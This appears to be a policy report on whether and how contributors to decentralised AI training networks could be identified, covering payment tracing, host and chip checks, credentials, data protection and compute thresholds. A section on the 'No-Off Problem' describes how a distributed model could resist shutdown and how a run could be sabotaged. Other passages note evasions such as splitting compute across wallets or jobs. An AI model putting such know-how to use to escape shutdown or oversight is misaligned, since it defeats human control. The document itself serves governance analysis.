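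Privacy tools do not always work as well as their users expect. The Hungarian research institute SZTAKI studied Tornado Cash, a mixing service that the US Treasury once sanctioned, and linked some deposits to withdrawals without breaking any cryptography. Some users had deposited and withdrawn with the same address. ZachXBT's matches relied on a similar weakness, since the amounts were unusual and the money soon left Railgun. A user who waits weeks and then withdraws common amounts is much harder to trace. ZachXBT also traced stolen funds to services that swapped them for Monero. Public tracing often stops at that point because Monero's ledger hides senders, recipients and amounts.

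An exchange may also fail to provide a useful name. Some exchanges do not require a customer's legal name, some are in countries that ignore foreign requests, and a customer can open an account with someone else's documents. JustM2J alleges that, before the theft, one defendant had discussed using exchanges that do not require a legal name.

Contributors who never sell their rewards are perhaps the hardest to trace. A thief usually sells stolen tokens eventually to spend the proceeds, but a contributor can leave rewards in the wallet indefinitely, especially if the aim was to obtain a model or gain experience training one. If a network awards only points, there are no payments to trace. The main targets of export controls may be the companies that need the money least, which makes payment tracing poorly suited to enforcing those controls.

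### Tracing afterwards and identifying beforehand

KYC checks let a company refuse a person it is not allowed to serve before doing business with them. Tracing starts later, when somebody already has a reason to investigate an address, and by then the sanctioned person has been paid and the computation has been done. Tracing can still support a prosecution, recover money or establish that sanctions were violated, and the prospect of being traced may deter some people.

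Theft victims also notice that their tokens are gone. If a restricted company contributed eight chips to a training run, nobody would lose anything, and the other contributors might welcome the extra updates. An authority would need a tip, or would have to trace every wallet in the run to find the company's.

The EU's check on larger withdrawals falls somewhere between the two. It gives an exchange a verified name for some wallets in advance. The exchange checks a wallet because of a payment and has no duty to find out whether it later joins a training run, though anyone can look that up on Bittensor's ledger. An authority with legal power over European exchanges could, in principle, take the addresses from a run and ask the exchanges which ones they recognise. It would get answers only for contributors who had bought or sold enough TAO there.

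Tracing a wallet to a person can also take longer than a training run. JustM2J named its suspects almost seven months after the last theft, even though many millions of dollars were at stake and a forensic investigator was at work from the first month. Covenant-72B's training took roughly 80 days.

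## Should contributors be identified, and at what point could it be done?

Tracing a wallet can take longer than a training run, so an authority that wants to keep someone out of a network has to know who they are before they join, or at least before the network pays them. Researchers disagree about whether this would be worth the effort.

Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to make large runs harder to detect and stop, but they also think cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries against concentrated power. Contributors could train a shared model on private data, such as readings from their cars, without handing the data to a central company. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if the networks stay well behind the leading laboratories and society can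 develop adequate defences.

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, doubts that identity checks would be widely adopted. Marketplaces for decentralised computing power, such as Akash, advertise unrestricted access, and Kembery thinks they would be unlikely to check their customers even if they could. If one did, users who value privacy could move to another. The first prediction fits Bittensor but not Ratio1, which checks everyone who supplies a machine. The second is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on a training network.

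Long (2024), who works at Pluralis, is more optimistic about the networks in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*. Long concedes that a model trained this way might be impossible to switch off, but argues that open design and shared control would make such networks safer overall than today's AI companies.

### The No-Off Problem

Long thinks the most significant long-term risk of these networks is that a model may be hard to shut down, and calls this the No-Off Problem. A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but a model split across many owners' machines, with spare copies of each part, would keep running as long as the machines still online held every part. Stopping it would require the owners to agree to disconnect within a short time. If the model earned them money, they would have a reason to stay connected, and other people would have a reason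 to join.

Long describes a possible emergency brake for a dangerous training run. If a network checks only a sample of the work and confiscates a deposit from anyone it catches cheating, an outsider willing to lose many deposits could join repeatedly and submit harmful updates until the run failed. This would stop working if the network could check everything almost perfectly with little extra computation. Better verification would therefore help an auditor but make a dangerous run harder to sabotage. Vandals could also use this method, and it can't help once training has finished.

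The No-Off Problem is still mostly hypothetical. Pluralis ran the first and last sections of its 8-billion-parameter model on its own machines, so it could have stopped the run alone. The foundation behind Bittensor halted the entire blockchain after the 2024 theft. Nobody can recall Covenant-72B now that its parameters are public, but this is true of any open model. Kryś and colleagues point out that running such a model for many users still takes specialised chips, typically in large data centres, where a government can intervene. Governments would lose that option if a network could both train and run models without a central operator.

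Knowing contributors' names would be of limited help in stopping a training run. An authority could quickly call the two dozen contributors active in a run like Covenant-72B, but it could also call Covenant AI. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP might need more than 5,000 contributors at a time. Some would live in countries where the authority had no power, others would ignore it, and training would continue without those who left. Identifying contributors is therefore most useful for stopping small runs, which can usually be stopped without it.

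### Transparency about models and about people

In Long's proposed networks, the training data, algorithms and any changes to the model are public, so users could look for poisoned data or hidden behaviour, which they usually can't do with a commercial model. This is a good argument, and Covenant-72B supports part of it, because its team described the data and method and published the parameters.

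Public data and code make the model transparent, but the ledger shows only contributors' addresses. The data and code help a lot if the worry is that someone has tampered with the model, but hardly at all if it is that a sanctioned company is earning money or gaining experience from a training run.

Long's argument about shared control depends even more on identity. One malicious person would find it difficult to remove the model's safeguards, because many participants would have to agree to any change. This works only if they are different people. Giving votes in proportion to computing power avoids the need to count people, and Long accepts that larger contributors would have more influence. But a company that owned 60% of the machines could spread them over three hundred wallets and decide everything by itself, while appearing on the ledger as three hundred separate participants.

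Long also assumes that nobody can extract the complete model, since anyone who could would be free to modify it privately. The safety case therefore applies to a kind of network that developers are still trying to build. It does not apply to Covenant-72B, the largest run so far, because every contributor held a complete copy.

### How promoters used the June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026, the US government gave supporters of decentralised AI a new argument when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) attributes the order to the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company disabled both models for every customer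 to be sure of complying. It understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but disputed that this justified a recall. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that US export controls had previously focused on chips and tools, not on access to AI itself.

Cointelegraph's *Anthropic shutdown makes a strong case for decentralized AI* (2026) quotes Zach Pandl, head of research at the investment company Grayscale, as saying that the order "drives home the need for decentralized alternatives". Pandl also expected more demand for Bittensor. The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI* reports that Bittensor's TAO rose by about 39% over the following days, then lost most of the gain. Jake Brukhman, whose investment firm backs companies that build training networks, argued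 that people had access to AI only as long as large companies and the government allowed it.

The order showed that a government can cut off a commercial model within hours. But it concerned two finished models that a company offered as a service, and it did not restrict training, contributors or models that people had already downloaded. Galaxy (2026), a financial firm that may itself hold such tokens, told its clients that the first protection against this risk was to run an open model on their own machines, which requires no cryptocurrency. Training networks can add to the supply of open models, but so can any company that publishes one. Galaxy also described training networks as orders of magnitude behind the leading models and warned that they could become a target for regulators.

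Haseeb Qureshi of the crypto investment firm Dragonfly saw a danger in the unrestricted access that other investors in the field were celebrating. He told The Defiant that it would extend to hostile states: "I don't want North Korea to have Mythos."

The order also supports an argument for identifying contributors that its critics mostly overlooked. It applied by nationality, which online services often do not record. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls to assess their users' nationality. If a training network received a similar order about its contributors and knew only their wallets, it would have to exclude everyone or disobey. Reliable records would protect the contributors whom the order did not cover, but they would also make it easier to exclude the others,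 which many supporters of these networks want to prevent.

### Where a check could take place

A run creator could check everyone's identity before they joined. This is the only check that would identify all contributors before they did any work, including those who own their machines and never sell a token. It would also be the most burdensome, because someone who wanted to lend a graphics card for an evening would have to send a passport to a project they might barely know. The project would have to keep the documents safe, and thieves could use a leaked list to find people who own expensive chips and cryptocurrency.

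A project can use an admission list without checking passports or excluding volunteers. Long cites an earlier project that accepted only machines on an approved list. Its volunteers used home computers to finish in 22 days what would have taken a standard eight-chip server more than three months. The model had only 72.5 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about large runs. On Bittensor, a validator could do something similar by scoring any wallet without an approved credential zero. However, the run creator would have to want this, and contributors could still borrow somebody else's identity.

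For contributors who rent their machines, it is more convenient to have the host check identity. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware. Billing records and the power to suspend customers are ready to use now, and identity checks could follow fairly soon. Coordinating providers is harder, since a customer rejected by one can go to another. Most renters already give a host an e-mail address and a means of payment, so showing identification would be a smaller step for them. But the host would not learn which training run a customer had joined, and contributors who own their machines would avoid the check.

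Contributors could be identified at payout, when they sell tokens for ordinary money or a company pays them directly. This would add little work for anyone who already has a verified exchange account. The check would identify the person who collected the money, though not necessarily the one who ran the machine, and by then the training would be over. It fails if contributors keep their tokens or trade them privately, and it can't be used in an unpaid run such as Pluralis-8B.

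This last gap matters more if unpaid runs can become large. Long thinks they can't and, like Epoch AI, contrasts Folding@home's volunteers with Bitcoin's paid participants. Even at its peak, Folding@home had only about 1/290 of the theoretical speed of the H100 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. If Long is right, a payout check would reach most contributors to the largest runs. It would still miss a company that took part to obtain the model and did not care about the reward.

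### Could the chip do the checking?

Chips could answer two questions that the ledger leaves open: where a machine is and how much it computes.

To check a location, a trusted server would send the chip a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key built in at the factory. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the signed reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 in each direction, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The 80-millisecond limit that Pluralis sets for contributors would by itself prove only that a machine was within 12,000 kilometres. Replies to several servers would narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million in total over several years. Ansari also says that the H100 already has suitable security hardware.

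Location checks would identify a chip and its rough location, not the person using it. A customer in Tehran who rented a server in Frankfurt would appear to be in Frankfurt. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes combining location checks with identity checks on buyers and a worldwide register of chips. Such a register could connect a machine in somebody's office to its buyer without help from a host or a network. The proposal goes well beyond identification, to a system that could halt all training above a set amount of compute.

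Counting a chip's operations is further off. The H100 has internal counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. A secure counter would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to estimates that Ansari cites, and another four years to become widespread. If chip makers started at the end of 2026, secure counters would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Even then, each chip would count only its own operations, so someone would still have to find out which chips had worked on the same model.

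A small contributor would have no forms to fill in, but might have to accept hardware that somebody else could inspect or even disable. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving the United States such power. Older chips would lack the new functions, and governments might be reluctant to require them in ordinary gaming cards.

### Leaving contributors unnamed

The remaining option is to identify only the run creator. Contributors would not have to prove their identity, and a regulator would still learn who had chosen the model and data. The run creator could also report the total compute. Current laws go further and require some AI developers to assess risks and report serious incidents. Those duties most likely fall on the run creator too, so a list of thousands of contributors' names would do little to help enforce them.

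| Place of the check | Who would do it | What it would reveal | Cost to a small contributor | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission list | Run creator or validator | Who registered, before work starts | High: documents and the risk of a leak | No willing gatekeeper; borrowed identities |
| Host | Cloud company | Who rented which chips, and for how long | Fairly low for renters | Privately owned machines; hosts that do not check |
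| Payout | Exchange or paying company | Who collected the money | Low with an existing exchange account | Unpaid runs; tokens kept or traded privately |
| Chip | Chip maker or regulator | Which chip, roughly where, and perhaps how much it computed | No paperwork, but less control over the hardware | Older chips; remote users |
| Run creator only | Regulator | Who designed the run, and its total compute | None | Pseudonymous run creators; rules about contributors themselves |

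The last option fails where the law concerns contributors. For example, a named run creator can still pay a sanctioned person by accident. Export controls fit sellers and hosts better, because they know where chips are and who rents them. There is a reasonable case for using different checks for different rules, but a fairly weak one for making every contributor register because some rule might apply to one of them.

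### Proving a fact without giving a name

A network that needs to exclude sanctioned people could do so without knowing everyone else's name by asking for a digital credential, which involves an issuer, a holder and a proof.

A contributor in Portugal might ask her bank to issue a credential. The bank checks her passport, compares her name with the sanctions list and signs the credential, which records the result. She keeps it on her phone. When she joins a run, her software creates a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that lets the recipient verify a statement without learning anything else. Here the statement is that an approved issuer signed her credential this month and found that she was not on the list. The proof also includes her wallet address, so nobody can copy it and use it with another wallet. The run creator checks the proof with the bank's public key and never sees her name.

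The sanctions list changes, so a contributor would need to renew the credential regularly. US sanctions also cover companies that listed people own, so a bank would have to check a company's owners before vouching for it. A run creator that relied on a mistaken credential could still be liable, though OFAC would probably treat the check as an honest effort to comply.

Somebody also has to decide who can recover a contributor's name. If the bank records which wallet belongs to which customer, a court can order it to hand over the name, but the bank could also monitor what its customers do. If nobody can recover the name, the contributor has strong privacy, but an investigator cannot identify them. A compromise is to encrypt the name and split the key between, say, the bank, a court and a data protection authority, so that any two of them can decrypt it together. One dishonest keyholder could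 not then reveal the name alone, although two could if they cooperated.

In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues propose a credential with strong privacy, which proves only that its holder is a real person. An issuer gives each person at most one, and the holder has a different pseudonym at each online service. This prevents one person from posing as fifty at the same service. Different services can't link a holder's pseudonyms, even with the issuer's help.

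Personhood credentials would make it possible to count the people on a training network. If each of Covenant-72B's registrations had required one, "at least 70" would have been a count of individuals, provided nobody had sold or lent theirs. The credentials would also make Long's shared control more credible. But a personhood credential does not show that someone is absent from a sanctions list, and a regulator could not use it to add up one person's work on two networks. It is also a poor fit for companies, which probably own many of the eight-chip servers and are the main concern of export controls.

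Two systems already in use differ in whether a user's identity can be recovered later. World ID photographs a person's irises to check that they have not enrolled before, then lets them prove to websites that they are a unique human without giving a name. Its use of biometric data has been contentious, and in December 2024 the Bavarian data protection authority ordered the organisation behind it to introduce a deletion procedure that complied with EU law. Coinbase Verifications attaches a public note to a customer's wallet address, confirming that the exchange has verified the account or the customer's country. The note does not name the customer, but Coinbase knows whose wallet it is. None of the large training networks appears to require either system.

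### Personal data on a permanent ledger

A network that identified contributors would have to be careful about storing their identities on a public ledger, because ledgers of this kind are designed to prevent changes and deletions, while EU law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data corrected or erased.

The European Data Protection Board, which represents national data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025. It considers a wallet's public key to be personal data if someone could reasonably use it to identify a living person. It advises against putting personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles, and says technical impossibility does not excuse breaking the law. The guidelines do not bind courts. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a separate case that pseudonymised data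 is not necessarily personal data for everyone who receives it, because some recipients have no realistic way to identify the person. So the same address could be personal data for an exchange that knows its owner, but not for a stranger reading the ledger.

Names and passport scans should be kept off-chain. Even publishing a hash of a passport number would be unsafe, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, and an ordinary computer could hash them all and find the match within minutes. To prevent this, the network could add a long random number to the passport number before hashing and keep the random number off-chain. Deleting the random number later would make the hash practically useless for finding the person.

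The audit records that would help a regulator are harder to reconcile with erasure. If a contributor signs a hash of every update, the ledger permanently connects their wallet to the run, and anyone who identifies the wallet ten years later can see what they did. Using a new address for each run would limit this exposure, but it would hide that the same person had taken part in several runs. The Board encourages the operators of a public blockchain to form a legal entity that can take responsibility for the data. If a training network did this, regulators would have an identifiable organisation to deal with, which they otherwise struggle to find.

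Data protection law does not prohibit identity checks. If another EU law required them, a run creator would have a clear reason to collect contributors' details. Without such a law, the creator would have to justify collecting them, which could be difficult for a small research run that paid nobody. Asking every volunteer for a passport as a precaution might break data protection law.

### Should the duty depend on compute?

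Kembery suggests letting people use a decentralised platform anonymously up to a certain amount of compute. Above that amount, they would have to give personal information or explain what they were doing. The proposal covers people who buy computing power, so a training network would need a different version for people who supply it.

A limit based on each contributor's own compute would apply to almost nobody. The average place in the network supplied about 2 × 10²² FLOP over the whole Covenant-72B run. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could hide the training run for the language model BLOOM, which was slightly larger than Covenant-72B's, by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP. A limit based on the whole run avoids this problem, but it would treat someone with one graphics card the same as a company with a thousand chips.

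Combining a threshold for the run with one for the contributor would be fairer. A rule could require identification only in runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and only from contributors who supplied more than 1% of the total. If 510 machines contributed equally, an operator with one machine would supply about 0.2% and stay unnamed. An operator with fifty would supply nearly 10% and have to register. It could evade the rule by using fifty wallets, so the network would need a credential that limited each person to one wallet. A company could still register its machines under fifty employees' names, but it would have to involve all of them in the deception.

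The run creator could apply such a rule from the first day, because it chooses the model's size and the amount of text in advance. Waiting until the run crossed the threshold would miss contributors who had already left. In Pluralis-8B, machines left 607 times in 40 days.

Any threshold would need regular review as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower it when new models reach a given level of performance with less computing power. But Ansari cites a warning that thresholds low enough to stop attacks with very small models would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects.

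Kembery would first want to know who uses decentralised computing, what for, how much they value anonymity, which details they want to keep private and whether their reasons are good. If the platforms add no real risk at their current size, Kembery thinks the law should protect them from excessive regulation. No survey of training-network contributors seems to exist. Until there is better evidence, a threshold near the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP seems more sensible than one that would require contributors to a run like Covenant-72B to give their names.

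This would not change sanctions law, which has no compute threshold. A US company can violate it by paying someone on a sanctions list for one hour's use of one graphics card.
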